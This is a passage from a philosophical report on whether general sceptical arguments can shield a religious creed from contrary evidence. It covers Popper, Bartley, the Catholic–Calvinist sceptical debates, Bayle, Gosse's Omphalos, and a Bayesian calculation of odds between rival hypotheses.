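Externalists can answer that a standard may be good even if nobody can show that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the Epicureans, who treated perception as a criterion of truth: a person who suspends judgement about whether the Epicureans were right still has working eyes. But Ruth and Thomas cannot tell from this which of their standards to trust.

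### Why people call trust in reason a faith

The modern version of the argument is about reason as a whole. Law describes it in his *Editorial*, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Any justification of reason relies on reason, so it is circular.
2. A circular justification justifies nothing.
3. So nobody can justify relying on reason.
4. Every justification of anything else relies on reason.
5. So nobody can justify anything, and all beliefs are equally irrational.

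The last step requires the further premise that nobody can justify a belief by using a method unless she has first justified the method. This is far from obvious, since a child who has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable seems to have an excellent reason to believe that the cat is on the stairs when she sees it there.

The second step is also too strong. Someone who tests her eyesight with a chart is using her eyes to test her eyes, but the letters may still look blurred. Reasoning can likewise reveal faults in reasoning. *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism* (Lam, 2007) mentions the liar paradox, in which careful logic leads from the sentence "This sentence is false" to a contradiction. Passing a test that it could have failed is some evidence that a faculty is reliable, but not enough to satisfy a sceptic, because a faculty that was consistently wrong could also pass.

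The argument's best-known slogan, "irrational faith in reason", comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper considered a rationalist who refuses to accept anything that argument or experience cannot support. Neither can support that principle, so the rationalist ought to discard it. Popper preferred what he called critical rationalism, a readiness to listen to criticism and learn from mistakes. But he thought that arguments only move people who are already willing to listen to them, so argument cannot make someone adopt this attitude. He concluded that it rests on an irrational faith.

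Popper defended this faith on moral grounds, because he thought that people who give up argument eventually turn to violence. Lam reports that Popper, near the end of his life, recalled a young Austrian National Socialist who had told him shortly before 1933, "I don't argue: I shoot!"

Popper probably conceded more than he had to. There may be good reasons to listen to arguments even if they cannot persuade a person who won't listen, just as an X-ray is evidence of a broken arm even if the patient refuses to look at it. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, objects that Popper allows only two possibilities, the rationally justified and the irrational. Trusting reason might instead be a thoughtful practice, and people are not irrational just because they have not put their practice into words and defended it. Popper later softened one of the sentences in question,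 but he kept the phrase "irrational faith in reason".

### Bartley and the reply "so do you"

W. W. Bartley, a former student and colleague of Popper's, saw how believers could use this concession. His book *The Retreat to Commitment* appeared in 1962. According to a review that year in Kirkus Reviews (1962), two leading Protestant theologians, Tillich and Niebuhr, had embraced the idea that reason is logically limited and that everyone makes some ultimately irrational commitment. Bartley set out to disprove it. Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, quotes his statement of the argument that believers build on this idea, which goes roughly as follows:

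1. For logical reasons, everyone has to make some irrational commitment.
2. So the believer has a right to make whatever commitment he pleases.
3. So nobody has a right to criticise him for making it.

Philosophers call this a *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Bartley took it seriously because it threatens the rationalist's integrity. A rationalist who expects others to defend their deepest assumptions, but says his own is a matter of faith, breaks his own rule.

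Even if the first step is true, the others don't follow from it, since some unargued commitments may be more reasonable than others. We can still criticise the particular commitment Ruth makes, though not merely because it is unargued.

Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, argues that people who say reasoning must start from something unproved are looking for a starting point that will get reasoning going again. Most candidates, such as "Superman exists", would not do this. The starting point has to be strong enough to do it and perhaps no stronger, and if only one candidate qualifies, the choice is not arbitrary. Popper's faith that criticism leads to progress is a plausible candidate, but Ruth's creed about a prophecy and a war is not. Agassi prefers to treat rationalism as a working hypothesis that people assume so they can get on with thinking, rather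 than as an object of faith. A determined irrationalist can reply that he never wanted to rescue reasoning, but Ruth cannot easily say this, because she is arguing with Thomas.

### Bartley's remedy

Bartley himself attacked the first step. He thought Popper still half accepted the old assumption that criticising a position means showing that some authority, such as reason or experience, fails to support it or contradicts it. That authority must then be above criticism, so people can only accept it on faith. Bartley proposed dropping the demand for justification and keeping the criticism. In his "pancritical" or "comprehensively critical" rationalism, a person holds a position rationally if she keeps it open to criticism and it has survived severe criticism so far. She can test it against experience, compare it with other theories, and check whether it is consistent and solves the problem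 it was meant to solve. Every criticism relies on assumptions, but these are provisional and anyone may criticise them in turn.

On this view the traveller doesn't have to prove that the board is reliable. She only has to listen if a porter tells her it is broken. The believer's "so do you" also fails, because a rationalist who protects nothing from criticism has not made the kind of commitment the believer has. Ruth could hold her creed rationally on the same terms, but she would have to answer the criticism of it in the secretary's letter.

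Critics have raised several difficulties, including a paradox that Bartley set out himself. Let A be the claim that all positions are open to criticism, and B the claim that A is open to criticism. B follows from A, so anyone who showed B to be false would also have shown A to be false. But that would be a successful criticism of A, which would make B true. It seems, then, that nobody can successfully criticise B, and so that A is false.

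In *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism*, Taliga (2026) defends his 2022 answer to the paradox. The paradox depends on "open to criticism" meaning that someone could show the claim to be false. If it means only that someone could argue against the claim, perhaps without success, there is no contradiction. Cíntora, otherwise a critic, accepts this.

Logic is a harder case, because anyone who criticises the principle that a claim cannot be both true and false has to use it: a criticism works by finding a contradiction. Defenders reply that people can criticise one part of logic using the rest. But Cíntora points out that people cannot criticise the value of argument without arguing, and Bartley himself called it an "absolute presupposition" of critical argument. To Cíntora this looks much like a dogma. Alamuti, in *William Bartley Pancritical Rationalism*,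 concludes that Bartley cannot explain how a rationalist would use logic to refute his own claim to be rational.

Bartley said that a pancritical rationalist could be argued out of her rationalism, just as a democracy can vote to abolish itself. Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, objects that such a rationalist is supposed to accept every criticism tentatively, ready to revise it later. If a criticism made her abandon the critical method, she would have given up revising, so she could not accept that criticism tentatively. Hauptli concludes that some limit on criticism is unavoidable, though *No dilemma for pancritical rationalism* disputes this. Hauptli's argument seems to show what would happen to someone who had abandoned pancritical rationalism, but it is less clear that the argument is a problem for someone who still holds the view.

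Cíntora also worries that the remedy is too permissive. He imagines a creationist who reads Genesis literally and invents a new assumption to meet each piece of contrary evidence. The creationist says that his belief has survived severe criticism by his own standards, which put agreement with the text above everything. Taliga calls this "fake criticism", because real criticism tries to refute a view and the creationist keeps adjusting his to save it. Ruth did the same on a small scale when she suggested, without evidence, that a scribe had modernised the place name. Real criticism also needs values such as truth and fairness to opponents, which Taliga admits he cannot justify. He says that people can criticise values too, for instance by showing that one conflicts with another. That will persuade people who already care about such conflicts, but Sextus would call it one more assumption.

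It is also unclear why surviving criticism should matter. If it makes a belief more likely to be true, it looks like a kind of justification, and Sextus can ask for the reason behind it. If it doesn't, Thomas needs some other reason to prefer beliefs that have survived. Bartley's remedy therefore answers Ruth better than it answers Sextus.

### Whether the argument refutes itself

Law notes in passing that the argument against reason undermines itself, because if we cannot trust reason, we cannot trust the reasoning in the argument. Suppose Ruth argues that no argument gives anyone a good reason to believe its conclusion. If she is right, her own argument gives Thomas no good reason to believe her.

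The charge does not prove that Ruth's conclusion is false, or restore anyone's justification for their beliefs. It could be true that nobody has a good reason to believe anything, but then nobody would have a good reason to believe that either. Ruth therefore cannot claim to Thomas that she has established her conclusion.

A thorough sceptic avoids the charge by suspending judgement about scepticism too, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Sextus did. When a Pyrrhonist said "everything is inapprehensible", he meant only that he had so far failed to grasp the things he had looked into, because the arguments on each side seemed equally good. Ancient sceptics compared their arguments to a purgative drug, which leaves the body along with whatever it flushes out. On this account the argument only has to bring about suspension of judgement, and the sceptic can then give up the argument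 too.

This is consistent, but it leaves Ruth with nothing to defend her creed with. If the drug works, it flushes out her reasons along with Thomas's, and then the argument goes too. If Thomas comes back the next day with a second letter, she can no longer answer that nobody knows anything, because that was part of what she got rid of. If she keeps the argument in the cupboard for such occasions, she is relying on it as a premise, and the charge of self-refutation applies again. She may find that she still believes the creed out of habit, but in saying so she would be describing herself and not defending the creed. (Sextus himself was willing to follow ancestral customs of worship, but he did not offer this as a reason to think that the gods exist.)

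A sceptic does better to say that the premises belong to her opponent. Gisela Striker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads the modes as showing Sextus's opponents that they ought to suspend judgement by their own standards. Similarly, an auditor can apply a company's own accounting rules and find that the books do not balance, without approving of the rules. The charge of self-refutation does not apply to this kind of argument, because the sceptic need not believe any of it.

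But an argument from borrowed premises only affects people who hold those premises, and they can give one up. Thomas may have assumed that every belief needs support from another belief, and that reasons can never support one another. If it follows that he has no reason to think his train leaves at 9.40, he may decide that one of those assumptions was wrong. Ruth has to make the same choice. If she accepts both assumptions, she has no reason to believe the creed. If she rejects one, she may have reasons to believe it, but she then has to weigh them against the letter.

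### Three answers to the regress

Philosophers who want to stop the regress usually reject one of Agrippa's three verdicts.

**Foundationalists** say that a chain of reasons can stop at a belief that is justified without support from other beliefs. On this view, the traveller's experience of seeing "9.40" on the board justifies her belief that it shows 9.40. Sextus would reply that somebody else could just as well assume that it shows 9.50, but the traveller's belief rests on an experience, and nobody has had the experience of seeing 9.50. The sceptic can then point out that the senses conflict, as when a straight oar looks bent in water, and that people once found it self-evident that the earth was flat. Many foundationalists accept this and say that a belief can be a good starting point even if later evidence may overturn it. They still have to say which beliefs qualify, and some believers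 hold that belief in God does.

**Coherentists** think a belief is justified by how well it fits into a whole body of beliefs, much as a crossword answer gains support from the answers that cross it. On this view, justification doesn't have to run in a line from one belief to the next, and the traveller's memory, diary and bank statements can legitimately support one another. The usual objection is that a well-plotted novel is coherent too. Coherentists therefore have to explain how experience gets into the system, so that a person can't make her beliefs coherent simply by ignoring whatever doesn't fit.

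**Infinitists**, of whom Peter Klein is the best known, accept that the chain of reasons has no end and deny that this is a problem. They think the traveller needs only to have a further reason available whenever someone raises a real doubt about the last one, not to recite infinitely many reasons, which nobody could do. Critics doubt that a finite mind has so many reasons available, and ask how any belief in the chain can be justified if each depends on the next for its justification. Infinitism also suits Ruth poorly, since it would require her to keep answering Thomas's questions, and she brought up the regress so that she could stop answering them.

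## Testing whether the argument protects rival beliefs just as well

Even if Ruth finds a sceptical argument that works, she needs to know which beliefs it protects. If it protects her creed and Thomas's rejection of the creed equally well, it gives neither of them an advantage. She can check by replacing only her own belief in the argument with a rival one and seeing whether any true premise becomes false.

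### The substitution test

Ruth's remark about dreaming, written out as an argument, goes like this:

1. Thomas cannot prove that he is not dreaming.
2. Nobody who is unable to prove this knows anything about the past.
3. So Thomas does not know that the founder wrote the prophecy after the war.

We can test the argument by putting Ruth in Thomas's place and changing "after" to "before". Ruth cannot prove that she is not dreaming either, and the premise about the past does not depend on Thomas or the war. It follows that Ruth does not know that the founder wrote the prophecy before the war. A neighbour who thinks the founder stole the prophecy from his brother, or someone who thinks the founder never existed, can also use the argument. If it protects Ruth's belief from the secretary's letter, it also protects their beliefs from any evidence Ruth has against them.

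Other general sceptical arguments give the same result. Their premises concern what people can prove, what their experience would be like if they were brains in vats, or where their reasons come to an end, and never what anyone believes about founders or wars. Each argument concludes that, for every claim *p* of a very wide kind, nobody knows (or has any reason to believe) that *p*. A kind wide enough to include "the founder wrote after the war" also includes "the founder wrote before the war", so the argument applies equally to both. An argument that favours one claim over the other needs at least one premise that treats them differently.

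Local doubts often do have such a premise. Suppose Ruth discovers that the ink in the secretary's letter first went on sale ten years after he died. She can argue that he did not write the letter, so it is no evidence against the creed. But if there is another letter in which he describes the founder writing before the war, and he could have bought the ink used in it, her premise is false of that letter and her argument does not discredit it.

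A sceptical argument that fails the test gives nobody a reason to prefer one belief to its rivals. It may still be sound, because if nobody knows anything, a correct argument for that conclusion would have to apply equally to every belief.

A story about Jacques du Perron, a French churchman who later became a cardinal, shows how little a believer gains from a method that works equally well for both sides. Popkin (1960), in *Skepticism and the Counter-Reformation in France*, recounts that du Perron presented proofs of God's existence while dining with King Henri III. When the king praised them, du Perron offered to return the next day and prove equally well that there is no God. The king threw him out. If du Perron could have kept his promise, his proofs had given the king no more reason to believe in God than to deny him. Ruth's argument supports both sides as it stands, without the second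 speech that du Perron needed.

### Where the symmetry runs out

Some beliefs are much harder to doubt than their denials. If I have a headache, a demon may be causing it, and I may not even have a head, but it still hurts. The demon story casts doubt on "I have a head" but not on "it hurts", so it doesn't help someone in pain defend the claim that he feels none.

Simple logic is another exception, at least for most sceptical scenarios. Hickson (2017), in *Bayle on évidence as a criterion of truth*, describes a puzzle medieval philosophers discussed when they asked whether God might be deceiving us, in which God miraculously produces the warmth I feel by the fire while stopping the fire from heating me. John Buridan, in the fourteenth century, answered such puzzles by distinguishing degrees of evidentness. He gave the highest degree to claims that nobody can doubt, such as those that follow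 from the principle that a claim and its denial cannot both be true. He gave natural science a lower degree, because its claims are beyond doubt only as long as God does not interfere with nature. Buridan's student Albert of Saxony concluded that we do have knowledge of nature, though not of the most certain kind.

The possibility that we are dreaming or are brains in vats therefore does not protect a creed that contradicts itself. If Ruth's church taught that the founder finished the prophecy before the war and began it afterwards, Thomas could reject this without relying on any letter. Only the scenario in which a demon tampers with our reasoning would cast doubt on logic too.

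These exceptions are of little use in most disputes. "The founder wrote before the war" and "the founder wrote after the war" are each self-consistent, and neither describes anyone's current feelings. Religious experience is a mixed case. If Ruth feels a great peace when she prays, the sceptic's scenarios cast doubt on her belief that God is its source, and on a psychologist's belief that it comes from slow breathing, but not on the peace itself.

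People also disagree about what belongs on the list of exceptions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John of Salisbury, a twelfth-century admirer of the ancient sceptics, held that nobody can doubt the principle of non-contradiction, mathematics or the existence of God. Nicholas of Autrecourt, two centuries later, exempted only non-contradiction and whatever reduces to it. If John was right about God, belief in God has an advantage over its denial, and a later part examines a version of that claim. But even that would not establish when Ruth's founder wrote his prophecy.

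### Proving too much

Suppose a tenant refuses to pay rent because his landlord cannot prove beyond all possible doubt that she owns the flat. Deeds can be forged, he says, and registrars make mistakes. When he moves out, he asks for his deposit back, and the landlord replies that he cannot prove beyond all possible doubt that he paid one. The tenant's argument proves too much, because if it were sound, it would also establish a conclusion he rejects.

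This objection works only against someone who rejects the further conclusion. A tenant who did not care about his deposit could accept the landlord's reply and still refuse to pay. The objection shows that the tenant cannot consistently keep both the argument and his claim to the deposit, so he has to decide which to give up, but it does not identify the faulty premise.

Once Thomas has run the substitution test, Ruth faces the same choice as with the regress of reasons. She can reject the argument and answer the letter after all, or she can accept the argument for every belief and suspend judgement about the creed. Accepting it also means suspending judgement about whether her church has a founder and whether its services start at ten.

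Most people in her position look instead for a relevant difference, meaning some feature that exempts their own belief from the doubt but not its rivals. This is a reasonable thing to look for, but the difference has to survive the doubt that made it necessary. If Ruth says that an unbroken line of witnesses supports her creed, she is making a historical claim, and she has just argued that nobody knows anything about history. The difference also has to belong to her creed alone, so Thomas can apply the substitution test again. If Ruth says that God has assured her of the creed, he can ask what she makes of members of a rival church who say that God has assured them of theirs. (Critics of some modern defences of religious belief use an invented deity, the Great Pumpkin, in a similar way, as a later part explains.)

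### How Catholics and Calvinists used the same doubts

In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century France, both sides in a religious war used sceptical arguments, and each applied something like the substitution test to the other. In 1562 the Calvinist printer Henri Estienne published the first Latin translation of Sextus's *Outlines*. In 1569 he printed a larger edition that included another of Sextus's works, translated by Gentian Hervet, a Catholic who wrote pamphlets against Calvinism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both translators told their readers that Sextus would weaken their confidence in natural reason but leave the truths of Scripture untouched. Estienne and Hervet each expected the same arguments to help the Christian faith as he understood it.

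Hervet found Sextus in the library of his employer, the Cardinal of Lorraine. In Popkin's summary of the preface, Hervet says that no human science can withstand Sextus's arguments and that only God's revelation is certain. He thought the Calvinists were trying to measure God by human reason, and that a strong dose of doubt would humble them. But the Calvinists also claimed to rely on revelation. The two sides agreed that God's word was certain but disagreed about where to find it and what it meant, and Hervet could not settle that disagreement by attacking reason in general.

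Others had already drawn opposite conclusions from the weakness of human understanding. Erasmus argued against Luther in 1524 that questions about free will were too obscure for people to settle, so Christians should accept the Church's decision. Sebastian Castellio, a reformer, agreed that theological disputes were obscure but thought Christians could still reach reasonable conclusions by using judgement and experience, without submitting to the Church.

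The dispute, a version of the problem of the criterion, was about what theologians called the rule of faith, the standard for telling true doctrine from false. Luther and Calvin said that the Church could err, and they appealed to Scripture instead. Francis de Sales replied in his *Controverses* of 1595 that he did not doubt Scripture but needed to know how to understand it, and that Luther, Zwingli and Calvin disagreed with one another. He asked the Protestants why they and their minister couldn't also misread the Bible if the whole Church could misread it for a thousand years.

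François Véron turned such questions into a method of debate. He had taught at the Jesuit college of La Flèche while Descartes was a student there, and later became the French king's official debater, with permission to attend Calvinist services and challenge the ministers. Popkin reports that he did so well that a Calvinist church council forbade its ministers to debate with him. His method went roughly as follows:

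1. He asked how Protestants knew which books were Scripture. Calvin's answer was that the Holy Spirit persuades the reader inwardly. Véron replied that this made inner persuasion the rule of faith instead of Scripture, and that Protestants would need yet another rule to tell it from madness or illusion.
2. He asked how they knew what the books meant. A text does not come with instructions for reading it, and inner persuasion is no more reliable as a guide to the meaning than as a guide to which books belong in the Bible.
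3. He asked how they knew that their inferences were sound. Scripture contains no rules of inference, and since people sometimes reason badly, nobody can be certain in a particular case that he has not done so.

On the question about inferences, Véron objected that the rules of logic came from Aristotle, a pagan. Some Protestants answered that they came from Zeno of Elea, but Véron thought this was little better. Pierre du Moulin, a leading Calvinist, then pointed out that even peasants who have never studied logic reason in syllogisms. Véron asked why anyone should trust a peasant's reasoning over the decision of a council.

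The Calvinist minister Jean Daillé responded by applying Véron's questions to books other than the Bible. If the questions ruled out certainty about what the Bible said, they also ruled out certainty about what any council or any of the Church Fathers (the early Christian writers whom Catholics cited as authorities) had said. Jean La Placette's *Of the incurable scepticism of the Church of Rome*, which appeared in English in 1688, developed this reply at length. La Placette granted for the sake of argument that the Catholic Church could not err, but argued that its members still could not be certain of anything on its authority, because they would first have to know that it was infallible and what it had decided.

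La Placette first asked how Catholics know the Church is infallible. If they learn it from Scripture, they must be able to understand Scripture before the Church explains it, and his Catholic opponents said nobody could. If they take the Church's word for it, the Church is a witness in its own case.

La Placette then asked which decisions were infallible. Catholic writers generally excluded rulings on philosophy, and some excluded rulings on matters of fact, but they did not agree on a list. He accused them of adding exceptions as they needed them. For example, Pope Sixtus V had issued an edition of the Bible that a later pope, Clement VIII, recalled. Defenders of papal infallibility said that Sixtus's decree had never counted, because his messengers had not formally published it in the usual places. According to La Placette, nobody had thought of this condition before Sixtus's mistake.

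The Church Fathers could not settle the matter either. Pope Pius IV required converts to promise to interpret Scripture only as the Fathers unanimously did, but La Placette doubted that the Fathers all agreed on even one passage.

Side by side, the questions look like this:

| What the believer has to establish | Véron's question to the Calvinist | The same question to the Catholic |
|---|---|---|
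| The source | Which books are Scripture? | Which writings are really by the Fathers, and who is the lawful pope? |
| Its authority | How do you know the Holy Spirit is persuading you? | How do you know the Church cannot err? |
| Its meaning | How do you know you have read the passage correctly? | How do you know you have read the decree correctly? |
| What follows from it | How do you know your inference is sound? | How do you know yours is? |

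Véron answered his critics, though not always well. He told Daillé that Protestants who could find no firm basis for their views were left with complete scepticism, and he called Daillé a "new Pyrrhonian". This misses the point, because Daillé was showing that Véron's questions led to scepticism, not recommending it.

Véron had a better answer for Paul Ferry, a Calvinist who defended the reliability of natural reason. Véron said that he did not doubt it. He argued that to believe an article of faith is to accept it because God has said it, so a conclusion people reach by reasoning is not an article of faith, however certain, unless God has also revealed it. With this distinction, Véron meant to limit his doubt to the use of the senses and reason to establish articles of faith. That answers the charge that he doubted everything.

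But Véron's method does not favour the Catholic side. Popkin compares it to a gun that destroys its target but also, by its recoil, the gunner. A Catholic also has to find out what God has said, and he uses his eyes, ears and reason to learn who the pope is and what a council decided. If these are not good enough to support an article of faith, his faith fails along with the Calvinist's, and if they are, the Calvinist may use them to read the Bible.

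A Catholic could also argue that a living authority, unlike a book, can correct people who misunderstand it. This is a good reason to want a living interpreter, and it may mean that Catholics misunderstand their authority less often. But Véron had insisted that faith needs certainty and that the possibility of a mistake destroys it. Catholics can still misunderstand a correction, so they fail by that standard too. If they relax the standard, they have to compare the two churches on the evidence, and the Calvinists can do the same.

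The Calvinist La Placette showed that Catholics could not be sure which pope was lawful, but this did not help Protestants find out which books were Scripture. He believed that Protestant faith had much firmer foundations and left explaining them for another occasion. Until someone did, an onlooker could fairly conclude that Véron and La Placette had both been right about their opponents. Many of the Catholic writers seem to have avoided the problem by holding that faith in the tradition needs no proof, a view discussed later in this report.

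### Bayle's two abbots

In these debates believers aimed sceptical arguments at one another's grounds for doctrines. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, showed how a sceptic might use the doctrines themselves. His *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, which began to appear in 1696, is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* puts it, a "hodge-podge encyclopedia". Its article "Pyrrho" contains a conversation between two abbots. One of them explains to the other that nobody can defeat a sceptic without a reliable mark of truth. The obvious candidate is what French philosophers called *évidence*, the quality a claim has when we perceive clearly and distinctly that it is true. But a sceptic, the abbot says, could take Christian doctrine as his starting point and reply in this way:

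1. According to the doctrine of the Trinity, the Father is God and the Son is God, but the Father is not the Son.
2. So two things can each be the same as a third without being the same as each other.
3. It is as evident as anything can be that two things equal to a third are equal to each other.
4. So a claim can be as evident as possible and still be false.

Earlier sceptics had mostly asked whether people could tell which claims were truly evident. The abbot's sceptic goes further and argues that even a truly evident claim may be false.

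One of the argument's premises is a religious doctrine, the Trinity. If we substitute the belief that God is a single person, the argument no longer works. This asymmetry works against the believer, because only people who accept the Trinity get this extra reason to distrust what seems evident to them. People who don't accept it can reverse the argument and say that the doctrine is false because things equal to a third *are* equal to each other. Hickson notes that the Catholic philosopher Nicolas Malebranche criticised the Socinians, who rejected the Trinity, for judging matters of faith by *évidence*. Malebranche admitted that the objections to the Trinity were too strong for anyone to answer clearly.

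A defender of the Trinity can reply that "the Father is God" does not say that the Father and God are equal in the sense the axiom requires. If that is right, the doctrine does not conflict with the axiom, and the sceptic loses his example. If the defender accepts the conflict and gives up *évidence*, her doubt becomes general and extends to her reasons for believing in the Trinity. Perhaps she believes in it because God has revealed it and God cannot lie. Her inference from those premises to the truth of the doctrine is convincing only because it is evident.

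La Placette had made a related complaint against the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine of the Eucharist become the body and blood of Christ. He said the doctrine brought "an universal Scepticism" into Christianity, presumably because everyone still sees and tastes bread. Protestants could make that complaint without undermining their own beliefs, but the abbot's argument is more awkward for them because Calvinists also accepted the Trinity.

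Scholars disagree about what Bayle himself thought, though the abbot's argument does not depend on the answer. Hickson points out that Bayle defended *évidence* in his early lectures and again after the *Dictionary*, when he wrote that he agreed with "all the Dogmatists" that *évidence* is the criterion of truth. Hickson concludes that Bayle ended up as a kind of sceptic, but not the abbot's kind. McKenna (2017), in *Pierre Bayle historien de la philosophie*, thinks it is a mistake to read Bayle as a Pyrrhonian at all.

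### Fossils and a world five minutes old

The same test applies to a scientific question. By the 1850s geologists had concluded that the earth was vastly older than the six thousand or so years that many Christians calculated from the Bible. In *Omphalos* (1857), Philip Henry Gosse, a naturalist and Fellow of the Royal Society, accepted the geologists' observations but argued that their dates did not follow from them. The title is Greek for "navel", which Gosse thought Adam must have had despite having no mother.

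Gosse began with the fact that living things develop in cycles. A cow was once a calf, the calf was once an embryo, and the embryo came from an earlier cow. If God created the first cow, he had to start the cycle at some stage. Whichever stage he chose, the new animal would bear the marks of earlier stages that had never happened.

Gosse imagines a botanist who examines a tree-fern without knowing that God created it a moment ago. The fern has about a dozen fronds open or opening, about as many withered ones, and about 150 scars where fronds have dropped off. At roughly six new fronds a year, these would have taken about twenty-nine years to grow. The botanist can also see further scars too faint to count, so he concludes that the fern is at least thirty years old. His reasoning is faultless, but the fern is less than five minutes old. Gosse called such apparent histories "prochronic", meaning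 that they lie outside time.

Gosse then suggested that the same might be true of the whole earth. God might have had the globe's complete history in mind and created the globe partway through it, with rocks that already contained the skeletons of animals that had never lived. Gosse admitted that he could not prove that the earth's history runs in a cycle, but he said that geologists could not prove that it doesn't. Likewise, he suggested that light that seems to have been travelling for two million years might have begun its existence at the observer's eye.

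One objection was that this made God a deceiver. Gosse answered that a full-grown tree has to have rings, and that God did not put them there to deceive us, just as he did not give Adam a navel to make him think he had had a mother. The Spectator's reviewer agreed in January 1858 that a newly created tree would look many years old, but did not think that this explained fossils. The reviewer conceded that Gosse's idea might have some merit if each species had left only a single specimen.

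We can run the substitution test by keeping Gosse's argument and changing the date of creation. Gosse nearly did this himself when he told his readers that the moment of creation might have been "six hundred years ago, or six thousand, or sixty times six millions". Later he asked them to suppose that God had created the world in 1857, with half-built houses, ruined castles, ships at sea, half-worn clothes in wardrobes and bodies decaying in graveyards. His premises about cycles are as true for 1857 as for any other year, so they cannot support a creation six thousand years ago over one last week.

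Gosse needed another reason to prefer an early date, and he found it in the Bible. He held that physical traces can never show when a cycle began and that only testimony can. Since the rocks were irrelevant, he concluded, nothing contradicted the Bible's account of creation in six days. But a world that began in 1857 would also have contained worn Bibles, and people who remembered learning Genesis as children. Someone who infers from an old Bible that its text is ancient is reasoning from a present object to its past, just as the botanist did with the scars. If physical traces are worthless as evidence of the past, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the text is older than its reader.

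Gosse could reply that God vouches for the Bible and would not let it mislead us. He might add that a created tree must have rings, while no created book has to contain a false history. That distinguishes books from trees, but he needs to distinguish books from fossils, and he did not show that an earth has to contain the bones of pterodactyls. He claimed only that the earth *might* have come into being with such marks, adding "I do not ask for more". Yet he ended by dismissing all of the geologists' evidence as irrelevant, again moving from "you could be mistaken" to "you have no evidence".

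Bertrand Russell used much the same reasoning about memory in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). In the passage that Baldwin (2001) quotes, Russell points out that everything that makes up a memory is happening now, and that logic does not require the remembered event to have happened. So it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, just as it then was, "with a population that 'remembered' a wholly unreal past". Russell was trying to work out what remembering consists in, and did not mean this as a serious suggestion about the age of the world.

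The argument Gosse uses to protect his date of six thousand years ago from geological evidence would protect a date of five minutes ago just as well. The fossils, ruins, Bibles and everyone's memories would all have come into existence together. A geologist could not refute this by pointing to the rocks, nor could someone who believes in six thousand years refute it by pointing to ancient manuscripts.

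Gosse would surely have said that the world was older than five minutes. If he justified this by saying that we should trust memories and records unless we have a particular reason to doubt them, geologists could say the same about rocks. If he had no such justification and accepted the argument for every date, he would have had no grounds for believing that Moses lived or that the flood happened. He would need a reason to trust traces of the last six thousand years but not traces of anything earlier, and his argument about cycles doesn't provide one.

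Ruth should be even more careful with Russell's hypothesis. She can truthfully tell Thomas that he cannot prove the world is more than five minutes old. But if the world were that young, her creed would be false. There would have been no war for the founder to predict, and the prophecy would have come into existence at the same moment as the secretary's letter.

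## Calculating what general doubt does to the odds between rivals

Ruth can accept that general doubt protects her creed and its rivals alike, and still hope to gain from it. The secretary's letter had made her creed much less probable than Thomas's. If doubt weakens all evidence, it might at least narrow that gap, and probability theory lets us calculate by how much.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

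Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* explains that they measure how strongly evidence supports a claim by the claim's probability, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The blog post *Skepticism and Wacky Priors* (2008) describes the method as first dividing our belief among all the ways the world could be. When new evidence comes in, we rule out the possibilities that conflict with it and redistribute their shares among the rest.

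The **prior probability** of a hypothesis is its probability before we take the evidence into account. The **likelihood** is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Both are easy to confuse with the probability of the hypothesis after we take the evidence into account. For example, a two-headed coin is certain to land heads, but seeing a coin land heads once does not make it certain that the coin has two heads.

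For two rival hypotheses A and B and some evidence E, Bayes's rule says:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The upright bar means "given". In words, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Let A be the hypothesis that the Earth is billions of years old, B the hypothesis that it is about six thousand years old, and E what geologists have found in the rocks. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose A and B start out equally probable, and E has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.001 if B is true. Given E, the odds are 1 × 0.9/0.001, or 900 to 1 in favour of the old Earth. If these are the only two possibilities, A has a probability of about 99.9% and B about 0.1%.

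### A scenario in which both rivals are false

A defender of B now says that we might be brains in vats. That shows only that the scenario is possible. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument that you are a Boltzmann brain* (2024) points out that anything is possible unless it violates logic, including little red dragons that hide on the dark side of the moon. The scenario can't change the odds unless the defender gives it a probability.

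In this version of the sceptical hypothesis there is no Earth, so A and B are both false. We give the hypothesis a generous prior of 0.1, which leaves 0.45 each for A and B, and assume that the evidence has a probability of 0.5 if the hypothesis is true. We then calculate the new probabilities by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of the products, 0.45545.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the evidence |
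|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: old Earth | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 88.9% |
| B: young Earth | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.00045 | 0.1% |
| Scenario: no Earth | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 11.0% |

The scenario has lowered A's probability by about eleven percentage points. It has lowered B's by the same proportion, but B's probability was already so small that the change disappears in rounding. The odds of A against B are still 900 to 1 (0.405 to 0.00045). Raising the scenario's prior lowers both probabilities further but never changes the odds between them.

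### A scenario that leaves the question open

B does better if the scenario leaves the age of the Earth open. Suppose there is a real Earth, but a demon has arranged its rocks without regard to its age. In this scenario A and B are equally likely, and the evidence has a probability of 0.5 either way, so it is no guide to which is true. We divide the scenario's prior of 0.1 equally between them:

| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
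|---|---|---|---|
| Old Earth, honest rocks | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Young Earth, honest rocks | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.00045 |
| Old Earth, demon | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Young Earth, demon | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

A now has 0.405 + 0.025 = 0.43, and B has 0.00045 + 0.025 = 0.02545. The odds of A against B have fallen from 900 to 1 to about 17 to 1, and B's probability has risen from 0.1% to 5.6%. That gain is real, but about 98% of B's new probability depends on the demon. Anyone who now finds B more credible does so almost entirely because he thinks a demon may have arranged the rocks.

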